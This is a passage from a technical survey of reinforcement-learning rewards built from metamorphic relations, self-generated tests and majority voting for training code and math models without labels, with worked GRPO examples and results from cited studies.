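When each response passes with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same result is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. So the prompts on which the policy most needs to improve are the most likely to give no signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point and reports that every reward was zero in 18.34% of its groups. Singh and colleagues used the same fact to choose prompts. Training on prompts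 with a predicted success rate nearest one half raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, for the same amount of generated text.

Relations can also fail to correct a group in which every response is wrong. If all eight responses give the same constant answer and it satisfies the relation, they all earn 1, so the update is zero, just as it would be for eight correct responses.

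### Combining several relations

A trainer with several relations can reward a program only if it passes all of them, set the reward to the fraction it passes, or use a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i s_i$ in which some relations count more than others. The choice matters most when no program in the group is correct.

In this example, the policy has written four faulty shortest-path programs, and the verifier applies four weighted relations. Swapping start and goal must leave the length unchanged (weight 0.1). The lengths of the two parts of a path must add up to the length of the whole (0.2). Doubling every edge must double the length (0.2). Attaching a new node to the goal by an edge of length 1 must add 1 to the length (0.5). This last relation has the most weight because a constant output cannot pass it. The table gives each program's reward, with the resulting advantage in brackets.

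| Program | Relations satisfied | All-or-nothing | Fraction passed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right path but reports a length 1 too high | Swap, new node | 0 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.6 (0.42) |
| Always reports 0 | Swap, parts, doubling | 0 (0) | 0.75 (0.82) | 0.5 (0.08) |
| Counts edges and ignores their lengths | Swap, parts, new node | 0 (0) | 0.75 (0.82) | 0.8 (1.10) |
| Crashes | None | 0 (0) | 0 (−1.63) | 0 (−1.61) |

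All-or-nothing scoring produces no update. Scoring by the fraction passed does, but it reinforces the program that always reports 0 and does not reinforce the one that needs only a small correction. The weighted sum ranks these two in a better order, but it gives the highest score to the program that counts edges, which passes the new-node check only because the added edge happens to have length 1. With an edge of length 5, that program would fail this check too, and the same weights would rank the nearly correct program first. In this example, choosing a better follow-up input helps more than adjusting the weights would.

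If the fourth program were correct instead of crashing, all-or-nothing scoring would give it an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. Scoring by the fraction passed would give the correct program 1.41, but the nearly correct one would get −1.41, the only negative advantage.

Ordinary tests with known outputs have the same weakness. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on programming problems, using either an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test or a fractional reward for the share of tests passed. In the main comparison, the fractional reward sped up learning at first, but the advantage disappeared. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.9% of new problems at the first attempt with the fractional reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. A 4-billion-parameter model did worse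 with the fractional reward, at 44.2% against 46.4%. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from the fractional to the all-or-nothing reward partway through training.

These results came from updates in the wrong direction, not from a shortage of signal. Among groups with any variation in the fraction of tests passed, 77.5% had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test, and had a language model separate nearly correct programs from those on the wrong track. On 57.4% of the problems, the reward encouraged at least one program on the wrong track and discouraged at least one that was nearly correct. In one case, a slow brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a more promising program with a logical error passed fewer.

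Graded rewards can still teach a model a good deal without labels. Kadam's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{exec}} + \lambda_q R_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The first part rises in steps, from 0 for code that does not parse, through 0.7 for an output of the right type, to 1 for code that passes automatically generated tests. The second part favours concise code that follows the library's usual patterns, and the third is the share of the group's programs with the same output. Most of the generated tests check a single output, such as its shape, so they are not metamorphic relations. One test does check a very simple relation, that running the code twice on the same input must give the same output.

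To test whether this training taught the model to use the libraries correctly, Kadam compared its outputs on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials with the outputs of the tutorials' own code. The untrained model solved 21.4% of the tasks, a model trained with GRPO on $R_{\text{exec}}$ alone solved 43.6%, and one trained with the full method solved 51.8%. The full method also includes a graded series of tasks and a vocabulary of reusable code patterns, so it is unclear how much of the last gain came from the weighted sum. The tests were less reliable on longer programs. When the task was a single library call, 95.4% of the solutions that passed the tests also matched the reference output, compared with 76.6% when the task was a full program.

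### False alarms as noise

A false alarm lowers the reward of a correct output, and GRPO can magnify the error. A group of eight correct programs should all earn 1 and produce no update. But if a false alarm reduces one program's reward to 0, its advantage becomes −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong program in the group. If each correct program independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about a third of these all-correct groups contain at least one false alarm.

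Random false alarms slow learning but cancel out over many groups. False alarms that repeatedly flag the same kind of correct output teach the policy to avoid it. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a parser for YAML, a text format for configuration files. A language model proposed the relation that adding spaces at the end of a file must not change the parsed content. In certain multi-line text values the spaces are part of the content, so a correct parser violates the relation. The model's attempted repairs mostly fixed the relation for the kinds of input it had seen as examples. As a reward, this relation would penalize correct parsers and favour parsers that wrongly delete the spaces.

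The scoring rule affects how much damage false alarms do. If a correct program faces 20 independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it passes all of them 67% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring would give it no reward in the remaining third of cases, whereas scoring by the fraction of checks passed would reduce its reward by only 2% on average. Testing every program in a group on the same source inputs also helps. Correct programs then tend to fail together on an input for which the relation is invalid, so their scores stay equal and training does not favour one over another.

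### Relations as partial credit in NormWorlds-CF

In *NormWorlds-CF*, Xinqi Zhang builds metamorphic relations into a GRPO reward and compares it with simpler rewards. The tasks are small worlds made of facts, rules and priorities between rules. In one, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, another permits entry in an emergency, and the emergency rule has priority. A solver, an ordinary program that applies the rules exactly, outputs that Alice may enter.

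Zhang looked beyond final answers because a model trained only on examples of correct answers reached 100% accuracy on answers but scored 0% when it had to reject a wrong conclusion and identify the error. Adding examples of correct proofs left this score at 0%. It rose to 95% only when training included examples of the rejection task.

For the reinforcement-learning experiments, Zhang paired each world with four edited versions. Two of the edits are invariance relations, and two are change relations:

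- Reordering the facts, rules and priorities must leave the conclusion and its justification unchanged.
- Adding irrelevant facts or rules must also leave them unchanged.
- Editing a fact on which the conclusion depends must change the justification and may change the answer. Without the emergency, for example, Alice may not enter.
- Editing a priority must change how the rules interact. Without the priority in Alice's case, the conflict between the two rules has no resolution.

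The policy must compare the two worlds and fill in a record with five fields: the edit, and any changes to the answer, the supporting facts and rules, the status of each argument, and which arguments attack each other. Training used 480 pairs, and the main test used 240 pairs from new worlds.

Zhang compared three rewards. The answer-only reward mainly scores the answer field. The exact reward gives most of its credit only when every field is right. The relation reward gives partial credit, and the part of it that scores the name of the edit includes the terms

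$$\alpha_r A_r + \alpha_{\text{fam}} A_{\text{fam}} - \alpha_{\text{wrong}} W_{\text{fam}}.$$

$A_r$ is 1 if the policy names the edit correctly. $A_{\text{fam}}$ is 1 if it at least names an edit from the right family (invariance or change), and $W_{\text{fam}}$ is 1 if it names one from the wrong family. Further terms depend on the true family. For an invariance pair, the policy earns credit for reporting an unchanged answer and leaving the change fields empty. For a change pair, it earns credit for reporting a changed answer and for filling in the appropriate fields, even if some details are wrong.

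All of these terms compare the policy's record with the solver's record, so the experiment tests relations as a way of grading answers when labels exist and provides no direct evidence about training without them. A trainer without the solver would still know that reordering the rules must leave the answer unchanged. But to know what removing a particular priority does to the answer, the trainer would usually have to work out the answer with and without it.

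The first comparison used a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had already trained for 60 steps on the exact reward. After 60 more steps of training, it named the edit correctly for 24.2% of the test pairs if trained on the exact reward, 22.1% if trained on the answer-only reward and 33.8% if trained on the relation reward. Guessing among four equally common edits would score 25%. With the relation reward, the model named the edit correctly for 81 of the 120 change pairs and none of the 120 invariance pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run.

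The second comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model that had first learned the task from examples. The results are averages over three runs of 40 steps:

| Measure | Exact reward | Answer-only reward | Relation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the edit correctly | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Gets the family right (invariance or change) | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Answer field correct | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
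| Support field correct | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| Status field correct | 57.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| All four change fields correct | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| Training groups without signal | 44.2% | 31.7% | 10.8% |

The answer-only reward improved the answer field, but it also made the model report changes too often, including in pairs where nothing relevant had changed. The relation reward improved the answer field by the same amount and caused little of this over-reporting. The model trained with the exact reward was still slightly better at naming the edit.

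The relation reward also cut the share of groups without signal from 44% to 11%, so about 60% more groups could contribute to training, but the share of pairs with all four change fields correct rose by only 1.2 points. Li and colleagues also saw little improvement in complete correctness from a large increase in signal.

Zhang also tested the smaller model on worlds with structures absent from training, such as chains of priorities. It named the edit correctly 25.8% of the time with either the exact reward or the relation reward, about the level of guessing. The relation reward did, however, reduce confusion between invariance and change from 66.7% of pairs to 57.1%.

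### Adding invariance to a labelled reward

Other researchers keep the labels and add a separate term for giving the same answer to rewritten prompts. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, did this with models that answer questions about images. Their labelled reward is close to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. For the invariance term, they search for a small change to the model's numerical representation of the instructions that lowers this reward. They then penalize the difference in behaviour:

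$$L = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{changed}} \,\|\, \text{sg}(p_t^{\text{original}})\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the policy's set of probabilities for the next piece of text at position $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two such sets are, which is averaged over $T$ positions. sg ("stop gradient") treats the probabilities under the original instructions as fixed, so the penalty adjusts only the behaviour under the changed ones. Fixing the original probabilities is less risky here than in training without labels, because the labelled reward keeps correcting wrong answers.

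Tang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions with reworded instructions. The rewording lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points after ordinary GRPO training, 1.1 points after GRPO training on five different wordings, and 0.1 points after training with the full method. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the losses were 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5 points. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the invariance term. On the exam questions, a version that used several wordings and the new labelled reward, but not the search for harmful changes, scored within noise of the full method.

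Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested an agreement bonus more directly. Their problems describe the order of a group of people or things through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask a yes-or-no question about the two at the ends. Each problem has four versions, which differ in the order of the statements and in their wording ("Bob is behind Amy"). The policy answers each version four times, and every answer earns

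$$r = c + \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big\{0,\; a - [q^2 + (1-q)^2]\big\}.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $a$ is the share of answers to the other versions that match it, and $q$ is the share of "yes" among all sixteen answers. The expression in square brackets is how often two answers would match by chance. A policy that always answers "yes" therefore earns no bonus.

On twelve kinds of comparison that the model had not practised, training with this reward raised accuracy on the original wording from 61.4% to 87.6%, and agreement between two versions from 60.0% to 83.5%. But the bonus contributed nothing to these gains. Jiang and Zhai formed a separate GRPO group for each version of a problem, so within a group all correct answers earned one reward and all wrong answers earned another. GRPO rescales the gap between the two, so rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards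 of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. The bonus was too small to make a wrong answer outscore a correct one, so it could not change the update. The entire improvement came from the labels, and from only 28 of the 600 training steps. In the other steps, each group's answers were all correct or all wrong, so GRPO had no gap to rescale.

Jiang and Zhai then put all sixteen answers to a problem in one group and removed the rescaling, which allowed the bonus to take effect. The bonus changed the update's direction by only about 3 degrees on average, because the majority answer was almost always correct in the groups that gave any signal. Agreement rose by 1.8 points with one random seed and by 0.2 with another, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

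When the majority is so often right, an agreement bonus adds little to a label. Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls, so a trainer who measured only agreement could mistake a decline for progress. In another model, Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a text. Agreement between versions rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52% on the rewritten one.

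## Programs selected for satisfying relations

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the relations for each of the five programs scored at least 0.96, where 1 matches an oracle. This score is a detection rate, which measures the share of wrong programs that fail the relations. A trainer needs to know what share of the passing programs are right, which also depends on how many were right to begin with, so the score doesn't imply that a policy trained to pass such relations would be right about 96% of the time. Training also removes the wrong programs that the relations catch and keeps the ones they miss, so relations that caught 95% of the policy's wrong programs at the start will catch almost none of those that remain at the end.

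### The starting policy without its failures

In the simplest case there is one task, and the reward $R(y)$ is 1 if program $y$ passes every relation and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer also penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and so maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, as in the GRPO formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

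$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the second equation for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the first gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

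Every passing program therefore gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over every failing one. The factor is about 7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, and trainers often use much smaller values of $\beta$. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches $\pi_0$ restricted to passing programs. The relative probabilities of the passing programs don't change, so if a wrong program starts out three times as common as the right one and both pass, it stays three times as common.

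GRPO behaves in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) analyses a version without clipping and finds that the best policy in each round multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by one factor for passing responses and another for failing ones. The pass rate converges to a value above its starting point, but all passing responses receive the same reward.

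### How accuracy depends on the starting policy

Suppose right programs always pass and the relations catch 95% of wrong ones. If 20% of the starting policy's programs are right, 10,000 samples contain 2,000 right programs and 8,000 wrong ones, of which 400 pass. After training, 2,000 of every 2,400 programs are right, or 83%. If only 1% are right at the start, 100 right programs pass along with 495 wrong ones, and accuracy after training is 17%.

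In general, let $a$ be the starting accuracy and $m$ the share of wrong programs that pass. The final accuracy is

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,m}.$$

| Starting accuracy | Relations catch 80% of wrong programs | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

Training multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $1/m$, which is 20 when the relations catch 95% of wrong programs. Further training on the same relations doesn't raise the odds again, because the remaining wrong programs all satisfy them. The average reward ends close to 1 in every cell of the table, so the trainer can't use it to tell whether 17% or 83% of the programs are correct.

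The pass rate before training is more informative. It is 24% in the first example and about 6% in the second, and a trainer who knew $m$ could calculate the starting accuracy from it. But measuring $m$ on the policy's own mistakes requires labels, and at low accuracy a small error in $m$ ruins the estimate. With a pass rate of 6%, about 1% of the programs are correct if $m$ is 5%, and none are if $m$ is 6%.

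The matching relations in Li and colleagues' test of conceptual faults had a detection score of 0.275. Relations this weak would raise accuracy only from 20% to 26%.

### Lucky passes and permanent ones

One way a verifier can have a 5% miss rate is by accepting every wrong program with a probability of 5%, independently on each check. Every wrong program then earns 0.05 on average and every right one earns 1, so training multiplies the odds of being right by $e^{0.95/\beta}$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes more generally that as long as a noisy verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, training drives the wrong ones out, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise agreed with this prediction.

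With relations, the 5% may instead consist of particular wrong programs that pass every time. These programs receive the same reward as correct ones, so further training does not remove them. Both cases have the same advantage, $1 - \alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error rates defined earlier, so the advantage alone is not enough to predict where training will end.

Using new source inputs in every round catches some faulty programs that would always pass on a fixed set. The faulty shortest-path program from the 1998 report passes the swap test on one triangle and fails it on another, so it will eventually lose reward on new graphs. The program that always returns 0 keeps its full reward because it passes the swap test on every graph.

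### Where the simple case breaks down

The assumption that correct programs always pass matters least. If one correct program in twenty fails the relations, the 83% in the first example falls to 82.6%.

The formula also assumes enough independent samples for every kind of program to appear in proportion. A policy that is right 1% of the time produces a right program in only 8% of groups of eight, but it produces a passing wrong program in 33% of them. Training will therefore usually reinforce several wrong programs before a right one. A strong penalty pulls the proportions back towards those of the starting policy. Without a penalty, any mixture of passing programs earns the maximum reward, even one made up of a single wrong program.

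Real training differs from the formula most in that one network learns many tasks at once. Correct programs for different tasks draw on shared habits, such as reading the specification closely and handling empty inputs, whereas the wrong programs that pass may each be wrong in their own way. Reward for the shared habits accumulates over many tasks, which can raise accuracy above the formula's prediction. Accuracy can also fall below it, because a policy that learns on one task that a constant output passes can start using constant outputs on tasks where it would otherwise have rarely tried them.

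### Evolving programs with labels and relations

In *MTGP*, Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023) selected programs directly for satisfying relations. They used genetic programming, which starts with a population of mostly useless programs and repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the better ones. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted up to 300 generations, stopping early if a program passed every test. Selection was based on results from individual tests instead of a total score, so labelled cases and metamorphic tests could be mixed freely.

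The three problems were small. In Count Odds, the program counts the odd numbers in a list. In Grade, it converts a score into a letter from A to F, given four thresholds. In Small or Large, it labels a number "small" if it is below 1,000 and "large" if it is 2,000 or above, and leaves the label empty in between. Each problem had two relations, which Sobania and colleagues kept simple enough for a user with basic knowledge of the task to write.

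They compared labels alone with labels plus enough metamorphic tests to make 200 in total. With 25 labels, 100 runs of each kind gave these results:

| Problem | Passed everything in training, labels only | Passed everything in training, with relations | Right on all 1,000 unseen cases, labels only | Right on all 1,000 unseen cases, with relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 43% | 32% | 28% | 20% |
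| Grade | 83% | 74% | 4% | 14% |
| Small or Large | 94% | 58% | 2% | 7% |

On Grade, adding the relations more than tripled the share of runs that ended with a correct program, to 14%. But 74% of runs found a program that passed all 25 labelled cases and 175 metamorphic tests, so at least four-fifths of the passing programs were wrong. Doubling the labels to 50, without any relations, produced a correct program in 12% of runs on Grade and 11% on Small or Large. The 175 metamorphic tests therefore helped about as much as 25 more labels on Grade, and less than that on Small or Large.

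The relations explain much of this. One Grade relation requires an equal or better grade when the score is raised, and the other requires an equal or worse grade when it is lowered. A program that gives everybody a C satisfies both. The two relations are also equivalent, because a program that never gives a worse grade for a higher score can never give a better grade for a lower one. The two relations for Small or Large are equivalent in the same way. Neither Grade relation changes the thresholds, so a program that ignores them and always awards an A above 90 also passes. That program would violate a relation that added the same number of points to the score and all four thresholds and required the same grade, but the program that always gives a C would still satisfy it.

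For Count Odds, appending the numbers 2, 4 and 6 any number of times must leave the output unchanged, and appending 1, 3 and 5 must increase it. A program that returns twice the number of odd values satisfies both relations, as does one that recognizes only 1, 3 and 5 as odd. Requiring the output to rise by exactly the number of appended odd values would rule out the first program but not the second. Detecting the second program's error would require follow-up inputs that append other odd numbers.

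Relations also helped least on Count Odds. The share of right programs was lower with relations than without them at every label count that allowed a comparison: 20% rather than 28% with 25 labels, 35% rather than 46% with 50, and 59% rather than 64% with 100. On Small or Large, relations helped with 25 and 50 labels but not with 100, where the share fell from 35% to 29%. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. But the search found fewer programs that passed all of its tests when it also had to satisfy relations, and on Count Odds the relations seem to have excluded too few wrong programs to make up for that.

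Sobania and colleagues put more weight on a different measure, the share of runs that were correct on unseen cases divided by the share that passed everything in training. Relations raised this ratio in seven of the nine comparisons. They also raised it on all three problems when the researchers added 800 metamorphic tests to the full 200 labels. On Grade, for example, it rose from 48% to 62%. The measure makes sense for a user who can run the search again after a failure. But it can rise even when fewer programs are correct, as it did with 50 labels on Count Odds, where the ratio rose from 78% to 81% while the share of correct programs fell by 11 points.

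### Repairing programs that are nearly right

Selection should work better from a good starting point, which automated program repair usually has. The repair tool GenProg makes small edits to a faulty program and searches for a version that passes a set of tests with known outputs. *A metamorphic testing approach for supporting program repair* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents a variant, MT-GenProg, that uses metamorphic relations instead of known outputs. Jiang and colleagues ran both on 1,143 faulty versions of programs from IntroClass, a collection of beginners' assignments, and found the two tools about equally effective at repair.

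This is encouraging, since the variant needed no oracle. However, the original tool is a weak baseline because it also selects programs for passing an incomplete set of tests. Both may accept repairs that pass their checks but are still wrong. A repair tool also has much less freedom than a policy that writes a program from scratch, because most of its starting code was written by someone trying to solve the right problem.

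### Training code models without trusted tests

Several groups have recently trained language models to write programs using few or no trusted tests. Instead of metamorphic relations, they used agreement between programs or tests that the model wrote itself. The selection argument applies to these checks too, since a wrong program can pass any of them. Applying it to an experiment requires knowing how much ground truth the experiment used. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, recommend asking separately what information enters during training, generation and evaluation. Their example is PyTester, a model that writes tests from a task description without seeing any code, but whose training rewards came from running a reference program.

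*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar case. It trains one model to write both programs and tests, "without any ground-truth code as supervision". The training data contain no reference programs, but each problem comes with ground-truth tests, and a program's reward is the number of these tests it passes. The model's own tests earn reward for accepting programs that pass all the ground-truth tests and rejecting the others. Both rewards therefore depend on labels, so the 5.3% improvement in program accuracy is not evidence about training without labels.

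#### Agreement between programs

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, computed the reward without the correct outputs. They sampled many programs for each problem, ran them all on the same inputs and rewarded a program if its outputs matched the consensus. In one version, the consensus was the outputs of the program that agreed most with the others. In another, it was the most common output for each input, so it could combine outputs from different programs.

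A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way on half of a benchmark improved from 31.6% to 34.5% on the other half, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. When it trained on the whole benchmark, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44% and 47%. This drop is expected, because selection reinforces common answers and makes rare ones rarer, even when they are correct. Launer and colleagues found that their models often agreed on wrong programs and so were rewarded for errors.

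Training still benefited from two pieces of ground truth. The inputs came from the benchmark, whose makers had chosen them for testing programs, and training stopped when performance on a validation set levelled off. A trainer with no labels would have to invent the inputs and guess when to stop.

In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model invent ten inputs per problem and added the example inputs from the problem statement. They scored each program by the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output, then checked these scores against hidden tests. Programs with a score of at most 0.5 were wrong more than 91% of the time. Programs with a perfect score were wrong 44% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter model and 52% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model.

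In one problem, programs had to compute $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$ and print "inf" if the result exceeded a billion. All 16 sampled programs agreed on all ten invented inputs, including $N = 2$ with $M = 20$, where the result is far below the limit, and with $M = 30$, where it is above. At $M = 29$ the result is 1,073,741,823, and two of the programs printed that number instead of "inf". Comparing the outputs did not reveal this error because none of the ten inputs gave a result just above the limit. Checking a single output to confirm that it contains no number over a billion would also have required such an input, but it would then have detected the error even if all 16 programs had made it.

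The smaller model was correct on 26% of attempts before training. If every problem had started at that level, selecting programs with a perfect score would have raised accuracy to about 56%. Direct training on the score raised it only to 27.8%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. The gain in accuracy was smaller because the formula applies to each problem separately, not to the average, and the model had no correct program to select on most problems.

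Xu and colleagues did much better with a more cautious update. They ignored the higher-scoring half of each group and penalized the lower-scoring half, so that the policy moved away from unusual behaviour without moving towards the majority. They also limited how random the policy could become. Accuracy rose to 36.7% on a single attempt and to 46.3% within 16 attempts. The untrained model had solved only 40.1% of problems in 256 attempts, so selection among programs it could already produce is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Some of the gain probably came from generalization between tasks, and accuracy also rose on three other benchmarks.

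The reward used no correct outputs, but the researchers compared three values of the limit on randomness by their benchmark scores. All three improved on the untrained model, so this choice probably accounts for little of the gain. For metamorphic relations, the result suggests penalizing violations without reinforcing every program that passes. This would make no difference in the simple case above, because adding a constant to all rewards does not change the optimum. It may matter in practice, where a few early successes can dominate the policy.

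#### Tests that the model writes itself

A model can also write complete tests, each pairing an input with the model's guess at the correct output. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated tests written by a 7-billion-parameter coding model. A reference program passed 84% of the tests for one benchmark and 69% for another, and the remaining tests were wrong. The average test exposed only 6% of mutants on the first benchmark and 15% on the second.

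When Fan and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed all of these tests, its average accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.1% with a fixed set of tests and to 32.9% with new tests in every round. One incorrect test is enough to reject a correct program, and many incorrect programs pass every test.

ZeroCoder trains a model to write programs and tests in alternation. For each problem, it runs eight programs on eight sets of tests and looks for a group of programs and tests that are consistent with one another. Programs in this group receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Tests are rewarded for accepting a program from the group and for detecting mutated versions of it. Without any labels, average accuracy rose to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on which of four rules was used to pick the group. The paper's headline improvement of 14.5% comes from the best rule, which a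 trainer would need labels to identify.

Fan and colleagues also found that a fixed rule can become less reliable during training. For some rules, the share of selected programs that failed official tests grew as the model changed. To address this, before each of the 150 training steps they tried 80 settings of the rule on ten labelled problems and kept the one that most often selected a correct program. Accuracy reached 42.2%, close to the 43.2% of a model trained with ground truth throughout. The fixed rules reached at most 37.4% when the same ten problems served only as extra training examples, so the labels were evidently more useful for checking the verifier than for training the policy. Removing the reward for exposing mutants lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 35.3%, which shows that the method also depends on tests that wrong programs fail.

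#### Problems that come with their answers

In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026), a model reads the target problem and invents simpler, related ones. For each, it writes a program first and then a problem statement to fit, and running the program supplies the correct outputs. A second copy of the model practises on the invented problems before it attempts the original. This avoids having to judge answers to the target problem.

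This method raised the average accuracy of eight submissions by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues compared it with methods that need a verifier, which they tested with artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Those methods performed worse as the verifier weakened, as the selection formula predicts. A verifier that rejects 75% of wrong programs can multiply the odds that a selected program is correct by four, while one that rejects none leaves those odds unchanged.

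Yoshiyama and colleagues used ground truth to choose the problems. They sampled 512 programs for each benchmark problem, checked them against the official tests and kept the problems that the model solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. When they divided these by difficulty, the gain came almost entirely from problems with a solve rate above 10%. A trainer without labels would not know which problems were above that threshold.

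## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A policy can pass a consistency check on its own answers by being wrong in the same way every time. Several research groups have trained models long enough to see how often this happens.

### Voting on a single question

Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025. The policy generates many solutions to each question, usually 64, and the most common final answer serves as the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. This majority-vote reward needs no answer key, so the policy can train on the test questions before researchers score it on them.

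The gains look large. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, list results on three sets of competition problems, of which AIME 2024 is the hardest and MATH-500 the easiest:

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AMC, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7%, 15.8% | 28.6%, 48.9% | 32.7%, 73.0% |
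| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0%, 13.3% | 19.4%, 31.3% | 43.9%, 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0%, 36.4% | 12.5%, 71.7% | 50.4%, 88.4% |

Some of this comes from low starting figures. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 10.0% for the untrained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, while Liao and colleagues measured 0.0%. Both groups cut solutions off at around 3,000 tokens (word fragments), and a model that reaches the limit before stating an answer gets no credit, so training may partly teach the model to finish in time.

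Voting without any training also achieves much of the gain. When Liao and colleagues took the majority of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was right on 19.2% of AIME questions, 49.4% of AMC questions and 65.0% of MATH-500. The trained model, answering once, did slightly worse on the first two and 8 points better on the third. So on the harder sets, training mostly let the model nearly match the vote with one answer instead of 16.

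This is roughly what one would expect. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a question with two possible answers, on which the policy is right with probability $\rho$. The probability that a vote among $m$ samples picks something other than the policy's favourite answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

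More samples therefore make the vote more likely to match the policy's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. Going from 33 to 65 samples lowers the vote's error rate from about 12% to about 5% at $\rho = 0.6$, but raises it from about 88% to about 95% at $\rho = 0.4$.

If training then makes the policy give its majority answer every time, the policy agrees with itself perfectly, and its accuracy on each question goes to either 100% or 0%. Suppose the policy starts out right 60% of the time on six questions and 20% of the time on four others. Its average accuracy rises from 44% to 60%. But if it starts out right 90% of the time on four questions and 40% of the time on the other six, its average accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

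Real training is messier because the questions share one network. In Wang and colleagues' runs on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up solving about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had got right, and some that the vote had got wrong.

### What a wrong majority teaches

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 solutions, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 have other wrong answers. Majority voting gives the 18 matching solutions a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Under GRPO, each of the 18 gets an advantage of 0.88 and each correct solution gets −1.13, so the next vote will probably favor the wrong answer more strongly.

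Only four of the 32 rewards are right here, namely the zeros for the four stray wrong answers. The proportion can be much higher. If the most common wrong answer has only five votes, the correct one has three and the other 24 solutions are scattered over different wrong answers, then 24 of 32 rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues called this a "lucky hit" and offered it as a reason why training works even when the label is wrong. In general, when the majority is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

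$$1 - v - c,$$

where $v$ is the majority's share of the votes and $c$ is the share of correct answers.

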